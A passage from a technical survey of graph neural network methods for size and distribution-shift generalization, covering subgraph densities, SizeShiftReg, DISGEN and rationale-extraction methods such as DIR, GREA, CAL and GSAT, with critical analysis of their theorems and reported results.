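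In their experiments, Bevilacqua and colleagues instead follow common practice and divide by the number of placements that give a connected subgraph, according to the appendix. For practical reasons, they also use only patterns with exactly $k$ nodes. In the example, the triangle then scores $6/10 = 0.6$ and the path scores 0.4. These scores give each pattern's share of the connected subgraphs, but they no longer measure how common connected subgraphs are overall.

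Bevilacqua and colleagues build three representations from the densities. The simplest, $\Gamma_{1\text{-}hot}$, is the plain list of densities, with one entry for each pattern. A classifier on top of it has to learn separate weights for every pattern, and a triangle of three red nodes is a different pattern from a triangle of two red nodes and a blue one. To share information between such patterns, the other representations replace the separate entries with vectors from a GNN:

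$$\Gamma_{GNN}(G) = \sum_{F} t_{ind}(F, G) \; R\big(\text{GNN}(F)\big)$$

The GNN runs only on the small patterns, so the size of $G$ can affect the result only through the densities. $R$ is the readout. In the experiments, the GNN is GIN, the sum-based network of Xu and colleagues. Ordinary GNNs give some different patterns the same vector, so $\Gamma_{GNN^+}$ uses a network that can distinguish all patterns of $k$ nodes. Bevilacqua and colleagues chose RPGIN for this, which runs GIN on nodes tagged with identifiers.

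Densities of coloured patterns are still unstable if the environment changes the colours. The GNN versions allow a remedy, which is a penalty added to the training loss:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|} \sum_{F \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}_{H} \big\| R(\text{GNN}(F)) - R(\text{GNN}(H)) \big\|_2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of patterns, and $H$ has the same edges as $F$ but randomly redrawn attributes. The penalty is zero when the GNN ignores attributes completely. If an attribute helps predict the label in training, ignoring it raises the ordinary loss, so the network can keep the distinction despite the penalty. A strong shortcut attribute also reduces the training loss, so the penalty isn't guaranteed to remove it.

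### How large the graphs have to be

Theorem 1 of the paper bounds how far the densities of two graphs with the same $W$ can differ. It assumes that the environment leaves the attributes alone. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1,

$$P\Big(\big\|\Gamma_{1\text{-}hot}(G^{tr}) - \Gamma_{1\text{-}hot}(G^{te})\big\|_\infty > \epsilon\Big) \le 2\,|\mathcal{F}_{\le k}| \left( e^{-\epsilon^2 N^{tr}/8k^2} + e^{-\epsilon^2 N^{te}/8k^2} \right)$$

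The left side is the probability that at least one density differs by more than $\epsilon$, and $|\mathcal{F}_{\le k}|$ is the number of connected patterns with up to $k$ nodes.

The proof reveals the nodes of a random graph one at a time and tracks the expected density of a pattern given the nodes seen so far. Each node takes part in a fraction $k/N$ of all placements of the pattern, so revealing it changes this expectation by at most $k/N$. Azuma's inequality, a standard bound for sequences that move in small unbiased steps, then shows that the final density differs from its expected value by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-\epsilon^2 N/2k^2}$. The expected value depends on $W$ but not on $N$. Applying the inequality with $\epsilon/2$ to both graphs and summing the bounds over all patterns gives the theorem.

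The constants in the inequality are large. For $k = 3$ and no attributes, there are four connected patterns: a single node, an edge, a path and a triangle. Each graph needs about $7200 \ln 320 \approx 41{,}500$ nodes to guarantee with 95% probability that no density differs by more than 0.1. With $k = 5$, the value used in most of the synthetic experiments, there are 31 patterns and each graph needs about 156,000 nodes. For graphs of 80 and 140 nodes with $k = 3$, the right side of the inequality is about 15.8, which gives no information because a probability can't exceed 1.

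The theorem shows that densities converge as graphs grow, but it cannot explain good results on small graphs. Its bound has to hold for every graphon, so the actual fluctuations can be much smaller. For example, in an Erdős-Rényi graph with 80 nodes and an edge probability of 0.5, the share of node pairs joined by an edge has a standard deviation of only 0.009.

Choosing $k$ also involves a tradeoff, because small patterns have stable densities but carry little information about $W$, and the number of patterns rises quickly with $k$.

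### Results on graphs that fit the model

Bevilacqua and colleagues ran three tests in which the graphs follow their model closely. These are the test accuracies when all training graphs have one size:

| Method | Erdős-Rényi, 80 to 140 nodes | Brain graphs, 264 nodes to fewer | Coloured block model, 20 to 40 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| GCN | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| GCN, mean readout | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
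| PNA | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| One-hot densities | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Densities with GIN | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Densities with RPGIN | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

GCN (graph convolutional network) and PNA (principal neighbourhood aggregation) are standard GNNs that combine messages from neighbours in different ways.

In the Erdős-Rényi task, the label is the edge probability, which is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Every GNN in the table classified new graphs of the training size perfectly, so the failures come from the change in size. A likely reason is that neighbour counts grow with the graph. Nodes in the three classes have about 16, 40 and 63 neighbours in 80-node graphs, and about 28, 70 and 111 in 140-node graphs. A network that had learned to separate the classes by neighbour count would put the large graphs of the middle class into the top class, and so would get at most two thirds of the test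 graphs right. GIN's accuracy of 0.64 is close to that limit. When GIN was trained on graphs of 70 and 80 nodes, with the two sizes as environments, IRM changed its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.66. The task does suit the densities extremely well, since the share of node pairs joined by an edge directly estimates the label.

The brain graphs come from scans of 71 people with schizophrenia and 74 healthy controls. The nodes are 264 brain regions, and the edges join regions whose activity is correlated. Bevilacqua and colleagues held out 20 graphs, half from each group, and deleted random nodes from only the healthy ones, leaving them with an average of 178. Random deletion doesn't change the expected density of any pattern, so densities can handle this shift too, almost by construction.

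Shrinking only the healthy graphs also ties size to the label in the test set, so a network's score can depend on how its output shifts with size. GIN classified 74% of the validation graphs correctly. If it did as well on the test patients and misclassified every shrunken healthy graph, it would score 0.37, close to its actual score of 0.36. A network whose output shifted the other way would have scored well because of the same size difference. With 20 test graphs, each graph changes the score by 0.05, so the lead of the density methods (0.68 to 0.72) over GCN with a mean readout (0.65) is about one graph. The classifier also matters, since a support vector machine using the same one-hot densities scored 0.60.

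The block model also changes node colours between training and test. Each graph has two communities with an edge probability of 0.2 inside each, and the label indicates whether the edge probability between them is 0.1 or 0.3. In training, one community is 90% red and 10% blue, and the other is 90% green and 10% yellow. The test graphs reverse these proportions. One-hot densities fall to 0.50, no better than guessing, because the patterns that dominate the test graphs were rare in training. The GNN versions with the attribute penalty score 0.98 and 1.00.

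They did less well when the training set also contained larger graphs. With sizes 20 and 30, densities with GIN scored 0.88 and densities with RPGIN scored 0.93. GCN scored 0.84 with IRM and 0.73 without it, but both scores have standard deviations of 0.17, so the improvement may be noise. IRM could not have learned to ignore the colours, because both training environments had the same colour proportions.

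The graphs in this task can be classified without the colours. With two communities of ten nodes, a graph has on average 28 edges under one label and 48 under the other, so a threshold on the number of edges would classify about 97% of graphs correctly. At 40 nodes, a threshold on the share of node pairs joined by an edge would classify almost all of them correctly. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can remove a misleading attribute, but it does not test the harder claim that the penalty also keeps useful attributes, which would be its advantage over deleting all attributes.

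### Why molecules and proteins do not fit

Bevilacqua and colleagues then used four real datasets that they knew violated their model: NCI1 and NCI109, which contain chemical compounds, and PROTEINS and DD, which contain proteins. They trained on the smallest 50% of the graphs and tested on the largest 10%. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones, and is more reliable than accuracy when the classes are unequal in size.

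Averaged over the four datasets, densities with GIN scored 0.25, densities with RPGIN 0.23 and one-hot densities 0.19. Plain GIN scored 0.23, PNA 0.24 and PNA with IRM 0.25. These scores are far below the near-perfect ones on the synthetic tasks, and most of the advantage over ordinary training has disappeared. In *SizeShiftReg*, Buffelli, Liò and Vandin (2022) noted how much these scores varied between runs and repeated the comparison with 50 runs instead of 10. Densities with GIN then averaged 0.24, plain GIN 0.21 and PNA with IRM 0.21. The densities probably have a small advantage, but all of these classifiers perform poorly.

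One reason is that molecules are sparse. *Graph Contrastive Learning versus Untrained Baselines* (2025) lists an average of 29.87 nodes and 32.30 edges for NCI1 graphs. A graph with $N$ nodes has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, so if it has about as many edges as nodes, its edge density is about $2/(N-1)$, which roughly halves when the molecule doubles in size. NCI1 graphs average 20 nodes in the training half and 61 in the test set, so the density falls from roughly 0.11 to 0.03. Under a fixed graphon, the density would stay the same and the number of neighbours would grow instead. Doubling an average NCI1 molecule at constant density would raise the average number of bonds per atom from 2.2 to 4.4, although a carbon atom forms at most four.

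The densities of larger patterns would fall even faster with graph size under the theorem's definition. In a molecule, the number of connected four-atom subgraphs grows roughly in proportion to $N$, while the number of placements grows as $N^4$, so doubling the size divides the densities by about eight. Bevilacqua and colleagues avoid this in practice by dividing by the number of connected subgraphs only. The features are then fractions of the connected four-atom pieces, which can stay stable if large molecules consist of the same pieces as small ones in the same proportions. That assumption may be reasonable for some molecules, but it differs from the graphon model, and Theorem 1 does not support it.

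Attributes cause a further difficulty because they increase the number of possible patterns. With $k = 4$, NCI1 has around 300 labelled patterns and DD has about 200,000. Bevilacqua and colleagues kept the 100 most common in NCI1 and the 30,000 most common in DD. They avoided $k = 5$ and above because different graphs would then share too few patterns. A benzene ring has six carbon atoms, so it is too big to be a single pattern.

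The labels break the model as well. If size and label were independent, the classes would have similar shares among small and large graphs. They do not:

| Dataset | Share of class A, smallest 50% | Share of class A, largest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| NCI109 | 62.0% | 21.4% |
| PROTEINS | 42.0% | 90.2% |
| DD | 35.5% | 79.7% |

Whatever causes the link between size and label, size-invariant features leave out information that would help on these test sets. A perfectly size-invariant classifier could still do badly, so we cannot tell from a low MCC whether the features failed to be invariant or invariance was the wrong aim.

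### Simulating a change of size during training

Buffelli and colleagues drop the model of how graphs form and show the network artificial changes of size. For every training graph they make smaller copies by coarsening, which merges groups of nodes into single nodes and combines their features. They then train any GNN to treat the original and the copies alike:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{r} \sum_{i} \text{CMD}\big(f_\theta(G_i), f_\theta(G_i^{r})\big)$$

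$\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $G_i^{r}$ is a copy of graph $G_i$ with a fraction $r$ of its nodes, and $f_\theta$ gives the node vectors. CMD, the central moment discrepancy, compares the means of two sets of vectors, then their spread, skewness and higher moments up to the fifth. The penalty uses no labels for the copies. It lengthens training by about 50% but adds no computation at prediction time, whereas Bevilacqua and colleagues needed up to 20 minutes to count the subgraphs of one large graph with attributes.

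On the four size splits, with 50 runs each, the average MCC was:

| Network | Ordinary training | With IRM | With SizeShiftReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GIN | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| PNA | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Buffelli and colleagues report relative improvements of 21% to 30%, which correspond to about 0.05 in MCC. Every network improved on every dataset, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The largest improvements are on PROTEINS, where GIN's score rose from 0.25 to 0.36. Buffelli and colleagues also used GIN on PROTEINS to tune the penalty's weight and the coarsening ratios, so the results there may somewhat overstate the method's benefit. But with the same settings on a dataset of social networks from the music service Deezer, scores rose from 0.49 to 0.59 for GCN, from 0.55 to 0.61 for GIN and from 0.59 to 0.64 for PNA.

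It is less clear why the method works. The copies keep 80% or 90% of the nodes, while the test graphs are on average three to nine times larger than the training graphs. The simulated change is therefore much smaller than the real one and goes in the opposite direction. Stronger coarsening did not help. When PNA was trained with copies that kept only 10% of the nodes, its MCC on NCI1 fell to 0.07, compared with 0.19 for ordinary training. Merging most of a molecule's atoms destroys what identifies it, so forcing the network to treat the copy and the original alike removes useful information. Buffelli and colleagues expect smaller benefits when the size gap is much wider, and recommend adding larger graphs to the training set if small ones lack information the task needs.

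### Separating size from the rest of the representation

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks through Disentangled Representation Learning* that such methods leave too much information about size in the representation. Their method, DISGEN, gives each graph a size vector and a task vector. It tries to keep information about size out of the task vector and uses only that vector to make the prediction.

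DISGEN first trains an ordinary GNN, then runs an explanation method that scores how much each edge matters to the GNN's prediction. It uses these scores to make two altered copies of every training graph. One copy has its most important edges removed, which should change its label but leaves its size the same. To make a smaller copy with the same label, DISGEN removes up to 20% of the nodes, choosing the least important ones. If the GNN's prediction for this smaller copy changes, DISGEN removes fewer nodes. A contrastive loss then pulls the original graph's size vector towards that of the same-size copy and pushes it away from that of the smaller copy.

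A decoupling loss has to keep the two kinds of information apart. Let $H_t$ and $H_s$ be matrices that hold the task and size representations of all graphs in a batch. DISGEN finds the linear map $P$ that best predicts $H_s$ from $H_t$, and rewards a large remaining error:

$$D = \min_P \| H_t P - H_s \|_F, \qquad \mathcal{L}_d = \frac{1}{D^2}$$

If the task representation contained the size representation in linear form, $D$ would be zero and the loss infinite. A large $D$ does not guarantee separation, because multiplying $H_s$ by ten also multiplies $D$ by ten without removing any shared information, and a nonlinear relation between the two representations can remain. Huang and colleagues prove links between a small $D$ and a failure of separation, but for a large $D$ they conclude only that separation becomes more likely.

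Their test sets differ from the earlier ones in an important way. They choose the large test graphs so that each class has the same share as among the small ones, which removes the shift in class shares described above. Their F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, here out of 100) are therefore not comparable with the MCC scores. The averages below cover the large test graphs of NCI1, PROTEINS, the molecular dataset BBBP and GraphSST2, a set of sentences in the form of grammar trees:

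| Network | Ordinary training | With IRM | With SizeShiftReg | With DISGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 67.8 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 74.4 |
| GIN | 63.8 | 63.8 | 65.4 | 67.1 |
| Graph transformer | 70.0 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 74.5 |

CIGA, the subgraph-extraction method of Chen and colleagues, averages between 66.4 and 71.6 on the same graphs. These are plain averages of the individual scores. The summary column in Huang and colleagues' paper mixes gains in points for DISGEN with percentage gains for the other methods, which understates DISGEN's lead.

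The comparison also favours DISGEN because Huang and colleagues tuned it separately for each network and dataset but gave the other methods the settings from their original papers. On BBBP with GCN, the reported score of 85.6 is the highest from all the settings they tried, and the other settings scored between 80.8 and 84.9. Even 80.8 is well above the 76.0 from ordinary training, so tuning does not account for the whole gain. The printed standard deviations do not help in judging the noise, because many are around 0.02 points, while a single graph in the PROTEINS test set changes accuracy by more than one point.

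Both parts of the method seem to contribute. With GCN, removing the decoupling loss lowered the average on large graphs by 5.4 points, and removing the altered copies lowered it by 5.9.

Scores can still fall sharply when test graphs are much larger than training graphs. On REDDIT-BINARY, a set of online discussions, the average graph has 119 nodes in training and 1,320 in the large test set. GCN with ordinary training scored 93.9 on small test graphs and 41.4 on large ones, while GCN with DISGEN scored 94.1 and 45.2. Replacing GCN with a graph transformer, still with ordinary training, raised the large-graph score to 59.4, a much bigger gain than DISGEN's.

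The choice of network was also decisive in *GraphUniverse* (2025), which generates synthetic graphs for such tests. It trained networks to count triangles in graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 700. GIN solved the task at the training sizes but failed on larger graphs. The graph transformer GPS and NSD, a network based on a different kind of diffusion between neighbours, maintained their performance.

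### Adding larger graphs, and what theory allows

If large labelled graphs are unavailable, a designer can try to generate some. *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) studies networks that train on many graphs for reuse on new ones. For each class, it estimates a graphon from the training graphs, samples new graphs that are on average twice as large, and adds them to the training set. Adding just 1% more graphs this way reduced the test error, most of all when the training and test sizes were far apart. In a related experiment, shifting the training set itself towards large graphs reduced errors on graphs of 2,048 nodes, a size absent from training, but increased errors on the smaller sizes.

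The real datasets in that study were COLLAB, IMDB-BINARY and REDDIT-BINARY, and they suit graphons to very different degrees. *Graph Contrastive Learning versus Untrained Baselines* lists an average of about 20 nodes and 97 edges per graph for IMDB-BINARY, which means half of all possible pairs are connected. For REDDIT-BINARY it lists 430 nodes and 498 edges, or 0.5% of pairs. Sampling a graph of twice the size from a graphon keeps the same percentage of connected pairs, so the number of neighbours per node doubles. That is plausible for a dense network of actors who appear together, but much less plausible for a discussion thread.

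Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, ask how many training graphs a learner needs even when the assumption about growth holds exactly. They write the true rule as a weighted sum of pattern measurements, such as normalized subgraph frequencies, and assume each pattern has the same weight at every graph size. A learner can then estimate the weights on small graphs and reuse them on large ones. Their results cover predicting numbers and estimating distributions, both measured by squared error.

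The difficulty is the number of patterns. Up to order $k$, which measures how complex a pattern is, there are about $e^{k \log k}$ of them, so $n$ training graphs suffice to estimate the weights only up to an order of about $\log n / \log\log n$. Suppose that the patterns beyond order $k$ contribute an error of $k^{-\tau}$ for some positive $\tau$. The total error then falls only as

$$\left( \frac{\log n}{\log \log n} \right)^{-\tau}$$

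If $\tau = 1$ and constants are ignored, increasing the training set from a thousand graphs to a million reduces the error by only about a third. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that no other architecture, penalty or training procedure can improve on this rate for the whole class of such rules. If the contribution of complex patterns falls off faster than exponentially in $k$, the error shrinks almost as fast as $1/n$. Rules that depend on a few small subgraphs meet this condition.

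They contrast the slow rate with learning at a fixed size $d$, where the error falls as a power of $n$. With one number for each pair of nodes, that power is $\tau/(\tau + d^2)$. For $\tau = 1$ and graphs of 20 nodes it is $1/401$, so halving the error would take $2^{401}$ times as many graphs. The contrast therefore matters little in practice at realistic sizes, and complex rules are hard to learn whether or not graph size changes. The theory also doesn't correct for a wrong assumption about growth. If the weights of the patterns change even slightly with size, some error remains no matter how many small graphs the learner is trained on.

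## Extracting a subgraph and recombining it with other graphs

Subgraph densities and simulated size changes help a designer who knows in advance how the test graphs will differ. A drug company may not know this, or which atoms make a compound active. One family of methods tries to learn the division into $G_c$ and $G_s$ from ordinary training graphs, without environment labels. An extractor proposes a division, and most of these methods then combine each extracted subgraph with the remainders of other graphs. These combinations act as artificial environments in which the remainder no longer predicts the label.

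### Scoring and selecting edges

DIR (discovering invariant rationales) is the method for which Wu and colleagues built Spurious-Motif. Its extractor is a GNN that computes a vector $Z_i$ for every node and then scores the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$:

$$M_{ij} = \sigma(Z_i^\top Z_j)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and an edge scores highly when the vectors at its two ends point in similar directions. DIR keeps the highest-scoring edges, a fixed fraction $r$ of the total, as its estimate $\hat{G}_c$. The remaining edges form the complement $\hat{G}_s$. Each piece includes the nodes at the ends of its edges, so a node with edges in both pieces belongs to both.

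Keeping only the top edges makes training difficult, because training adjusts the network by following the derivative of the loss. A slight change in one score usually leaves the same edges selected, so the selection has a derivative of zero. A common solution is to use the scores as weights too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Let Invariant Rationale Discovery Inspire Graph Contrastive Learning*, draw a fixed share of the nodes at random, favouring those with high scores, and multiply each drawn node's vector by its score. The loss then changes smoothly with the scores. They developed this extractor for pre-training without labels, but its design does not depend on that purpose. Other methods keep every node and edge and give them different weights.

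### How DIR recombines graphs

DIR processes a batch of $B$ graphs in four steps:

1. The extractor splits each graph $i$ into $\hat{G}_c^i$ and $\hat{G}_s^i$.
2. A second GNN encodes both pieces. One classifier computes a vector of class scores $\hat{y}_c^i$ from the extracted subgraph, and another computes $\hat{y}_s^i$ from the complement.
3. DIR pairs each extracted subgraph $j$ with each complement $i$, and gives the pair the label $Y_j$. The joint prediction is $\hat{y}_{ij} = \hat{y}_c^j \odot \sigma(\hat{y}_s^i)$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors class by class.
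4. For each complement $i$, DIR averages the loss over all $j$. This average is the risk under that complement.

Training then minimizes the mean of these risks plus a multiple of their variance:

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_s\big[R(h(G), Y \mid do(S=s))\big] + \lambda \, \mathrm{Var}_s\big(R(h(G), Y \mid do(S=s))\big)$$

Here $h$ is the whole model, and $do(S=s)$ means setting the complement to $s$ regardless of the rest of the graph. A batch of 32 graphs gives 1,024 pairs and 32 risks. DIR combines only the class scores of the two pieces in a pair, so it never builds a new graph.

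The multiplication in step 3 gives unusual combinations more influence on training. Suppose the extracted subgraph is a house and its classifier gives scores of 2, 0 and 0 for house, cycle and crane. If the complement is a tree, which usually accompanies houses in training, its sigmoid value for "house" might be 0.9. The joint score for "house" is then 1.8, giving a probability of 75%. If the complement is a wheel, the sigmoid value might be 0.1, which lowers the probability to 38% and makes the loss more than three times as large.

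The complement's classifier learns from a separate loss that does not affect the rest of the network. After training, DIR predicts from $\hat{y}_c$ alone.

Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor based on the true $G_c$ has the lowest possible mean risk and zero variance, because replacing $G_s$ changes neither the invariant subgraphs nor their relation to the label. The proof covers only the fully informative case, in which $G_s$ adds nothing about the label once $G_c$ is known, and it requires that $G_s$ does not influence $G_c$. The solution is unique only if exactly one subgraph meets the conditions.

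The theorem applies to replacing the true $G_s$, but training replaces whatever the extractor leaves over. Chen and colleagues therefore object that the guarantee depends on how good the extractor is, and the extractor can itself pick up spurious correlations. Wu and colleagues also describe graphs that no extractor can divide. For example, each graph might contain several houses, and the shortcut might be whether they form a line or a ring. The shortcut then lies in how the houses are connected, so cutting it out can damage the houses.

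### DIR's results on Spurious-Motif

In Spurious-Motif, $b$ is the probability that a training motif appears on its assigned base. The node features are random, so only the structure is informative. Wu and colleagues used 9,000 graphs for training, 3,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing. The test graphs have 88.7 nodes on average, compared with 25.4 in training. These are the test accuracies, where guessing gives 33.3%:

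| Method | Balanced | $b=0.5$ | $b=0.7$ | $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.99 | 39.69 | 38.93 | 33.61 |
| IRM | 42.26 | 41.30 | 40.16 | 35.12 |
| DIR with $\lambda = 0$ | 45.87 | 43.81 | 42.69 | 37.12 |
| DIR | 47.03 | 45.50 | 43.36 | 39.87 |

DIR beats ERM by 5.1 points on average, and by 3.6 points without the variance term ($\lambda = 0$), so most of the gain comes from the extractor and the recombination. The IRM scores are weak evidence about IRM itself, because Wu and colleagues used random groups of graphs as its environments. DIR's accuracy is low throughout, and it still falls by seven points as $b$ rises from its balanced value to 0.9. The subgraphs DIR extracts also match the motif poorly, with a precision of only 0.19 to 0.26 among the five top-ranked edges.

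The fixed fraction $r$ may explain part of this. Wu and colleagues set $r = 0.25$, which keeps about nine edges of an average training graph, enough to include all six edges of a house. An average test graph has 131 edges, so the same fraction keeps about 33, and at least 27 of them lie outside the house even if the extractor ranks every edge perfectly. The classifier then has to find the motif in a subgraph that is mostly base, unlike the subgraphs it was trained on.

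DIR has to limit the fraction $r$ of edges it extracts, because with $r = 1$ the subgraph is the whole graph and the complements are empty, which leaves nothing to recombine. Wu and colleagues would prefer the smallest subgraph that predicts equally well, but finding it is computationally intractable, so they fix $r$ for each dataset. For ogbg-molhiv they chose 0.8, which keeps about 22 of a molecule's 27 or so bonds. A functional group is much smaller than that, so the supposedly invariant part has to include most of the scaffold.

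DIR also draws its complements only from the training graphs. If the test set has star-shaped bases and the training set has none, no pair will contain a star. Wu and colleagues suggest adding such patterns by hand when someone can foresee them.

### Why a rerun of DIR reached a different conclusion

Chen and colleagues reran DIR on their own version of Spurious-Motif as a baseline for CIGA, and at $b = 0.9$ it scored 41.9%, well below ERM's 49.6%. This looks like a failure to reproduce DIR's result, but DIR's score is two points higher than in the original paper. The ERM score is what changed:

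| | Wu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Local Extremum GNN | Three-layer GCN |
| Test graphs | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Choice of DIR checkpoint | Last epoch, according to Chen and colleagues | Best on validation graphs |
| ERM, balanced | 43.0 | 59.5 |
| DIR, balanced | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| ERM, $b = 0.9$ | 33.6 | 49.6 |
| DIR, $b = 0.9$ | 39.9 | 41.9 |

In the rerun, ERM gained about 16 points both with balanced data and at $b = 0.9$. Since the gain is the same with and without a shortcut, it probably comes from a network or training procedure that works better on the test graphs in general. DIR gained 12 points with balanced data but only 2 at $b = 0.9$.

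The choice of checkpoint could also affect the results. Wu and colleagues write that they stopped training based on accuracy on validation graphs without the shortcut, but Chen and colleagues found that the released code used the last epoch. In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues used validation graphs without the shortcut to choose checkpoints for every method. Practitioners seldom have such graphs, and those who do could train on them.

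DIR's results in the rerun also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points over five runs, against 4.6 for ERM. DIR scored 7.7 points lower than ERM at $b = 0.9$, but this difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it is weak evidence that DIR is worse. In a version with an additional shortcut in the node features, DIR scored nine points higher than ERM when the data were balanced and three points lower at $b = 0.9$.

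The two papers together suggest that DIR's advantage under a strong shortcut depends on the network and the training procedure. In the rerun, ASAP was a stronger baseline than ERM. ASAP is a pooling network that also selects part of the graph but does not recombine it with other graphs. It scored 57.3% at $b = 0.9$, although with a standard deviation of 14.5. DIR also took longer to train, at 107 seconds per epoch on one molecular dataset compared with 8 for ERM.

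### GREA: swapping vectors

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations*, wanted recombination to work on small datasets of molecules and polymers. Their method, GREA, scores nodes instead of edges and avoids running a GNN on each piece separately. One GNN gives every node $v$ a weight $m_v$ between 0 and 1, and another GNN computes a vector $H_v$ for every node of the complete graph. The two pieces are weighted sums of the same vectors:

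$$h^{(r)} = \sum_v m_v H_v, \qquad h^{(e)} = \sum_v (1 - m_v) H_v$$

To put the extracted part of graph $i$ into the surroundings of graph $j$, GREA adds the two vectors:

$$h_{(i,j)} = h_i^{(r)} + h_j^{(e)}$$

The classifier must predict $Y_i$ both from this sum and from $h_i^{(r)}$ alone. Adding a graph's own two vectors gives the ordinary sum readout. GREA has no variance term. It replaces DIR's fixed fraction with a penalty on the difference between the average weight and a target $\gamma$, so the extracted share can vary from graph to graph.

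The drawback of this faster approach is that $H_v$ comes from message passing on the complete graph, so an atom's vector also contains information about nearby atoms that the extractor assigned to the complement. Swapping $h^{(e)}$ does not remove that information from $h^{(r)}$. If a house is attached to a tree, the vectors of the house's nodes can still reveal the tree. DIR runs its second GNN on the extracted subgraph alone, which prevents this particular leak.

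On seven molecular datasets split by scaffold, swapping raised GREA's ROC-AUC by an average of 1.4 points with GIN as the underlying network. The effect was much larger on a dataset of 595 polymers, where swapping raised the share of variance explained in oxygen permeability from 0.40 to 0.93. But Liu and colleagues split the polymers at random, so this gain isn't evidence that swapping helps under distribution shift. Swapping gives the network many more training examples, and that alone can help when data are scarce. Their comparison also lacks an ordinary GNN trained by ERM, so it doesn't measure how much GREA as a whole adds.

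DIR did badly in the same experiments. With GIN it scored 50.8 on the toxicity dataset Tox21, which is close to guessing, while GREA scored 77.2. Liu and colleagues blame DIR's edge selection, which loses the context of each atom. However, when they added their own kind of swapping to DIR and kept its edge selection, its score rose to 74.5, so edge selection can explain only a small part of the difference.

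### The chemistry of pasted subgraphs

Swapping vectors also avoids the need to build a chemically valid molecule. Pasting part of one molecule onto another requires choosing which atoms to join and with what kind of bond, without exceeding any atom's valency, the number of bonds it can form. This is harder if the extractor selects several disconnected fragments. Liu and colleagues call explicit combination scientifically and technically difficult, which is partly why they recombine vectors.

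A sum of two vectors cannot violate valency, but it need not correspond to any possible molecule, so the classifier may train on combinations it will never encounter. *Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes a different criticism, that combining vectors produces too little variety. Its method mixes the complements of different graphs as actual graphs and then attaches the extracted subgraphs. The paper reports average improvements of 6.11% in classification and 7.65% in identifying the right subgraph. For molecules, however, combining actual graphs can again violate valency.

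Both approaches also assume that the swap doesn't change the label. This is true by construction in Spurious-Motif, where a house motif keeps its label on any base. It is doubtful for molecules, given the evidence from Park and colleagues that a functional group can raise potency on one scaffold and lower it on another. If a group blocks an enzyme only when a particular ring holds it in position, moving it to another ring may produce an inactive compound, which the method will still label active. Even a perfect extractor of functional groups would not prevent this error, because the group is only part of the cause.

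### CAL: attention and the backdoor adjustment

*Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Lin and colleagues, 2021) justifies recombination with a formula from causal inference. Its method, CAL, gives each node and edge two attention weights that add up to 1, one for the causal part and one for the "trivial" part. Each part has its own GNN layer and classifier.

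Suppose 90% of houses sit on trees, 5% on ladders and 5% on wheels. A classifier gives "house" a probability of 95% when it sees a house on a tree, but only 50% on either of the other bases. Its average over the training houses is 90.5%, because trees dominate. The backdoor adjustment replaces the frequency of each base among houses with its frequency in the whole dataset:

$$P(Y \mid do(C)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid C, s) \, P(s)$$

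If the three bases are equally common overall, the adjusted average is 65%. The two weak combinations now make up two thirds of the average, so training has to improve them. CAL approximates the sum by combining each graph's causal vector with trivial vectors from other graphs and training the model to predict the original label for each combination.

The formula holds under conditions that CAL does not meet. *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (2023) lists several, including that the variable in the sum is observed and that it blocks every backdoor path, meaning every indirect route that could create a spurious correlation. CAL estimates this variable with its own attention weights, and Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the set of confounders is usually unobservable. Each combination of $C$ and $s$ must also have a positive probability. If no training graph attaches a house to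 a ladder, the data cannot be used to estimate $P(Y \mid \text{house}, \text{ladder})$, and the network can only extrapolate.

CAL's causal model also differs from the earlier ones, in which a hidden cause $C$ generated part of the graph. Sui and colleagues draw the arrow from the graph to $C$, and their $Y$ is the classifier's prediction. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) observes that adjustment-based methods generally treat the causal feature as information decoded from the input. The adjustment formula then describes how to make a prediction depend on one decoded feature and not another, but it cannot identify which feature causes the real label.

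CAL has a loss meant to separate the two parts. It pushes the trivial part's predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes, whereas DIR trains its complement classifier to predict the label as well as possible. But a classifier that always outputs equal probabilities satisfies CAL's loss perfectly, whatever the attention weights are. Sui and colleagues also argue that the causal part will not grow into the whole graph, because it shares more information with the label than the full graph does. That cannot be literally true, since selecting part of a graph never adds information, although a smaller subgraph may still be easier to learn from.

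### GSAT: random edges with an information penalty

GSAT (graph stochastic attention) does not recombine graphs. Its extractor gives each edge $e$ a probability $p_e$, and during training it keeps or drops the edge at random according to that probability. A smooth approximation of the zero-or-one choice allows the loss to adjust $p_e$. The training objective adds a penalty to the classification loss:

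$$\ell(f(\hat{G}_c), Y) + \lambda \sum_e \left[ p_e \ln \frac{p_e}{q} + (1 - p_e) \ln \frac{1 - p_e}{1 - q} \right]$$

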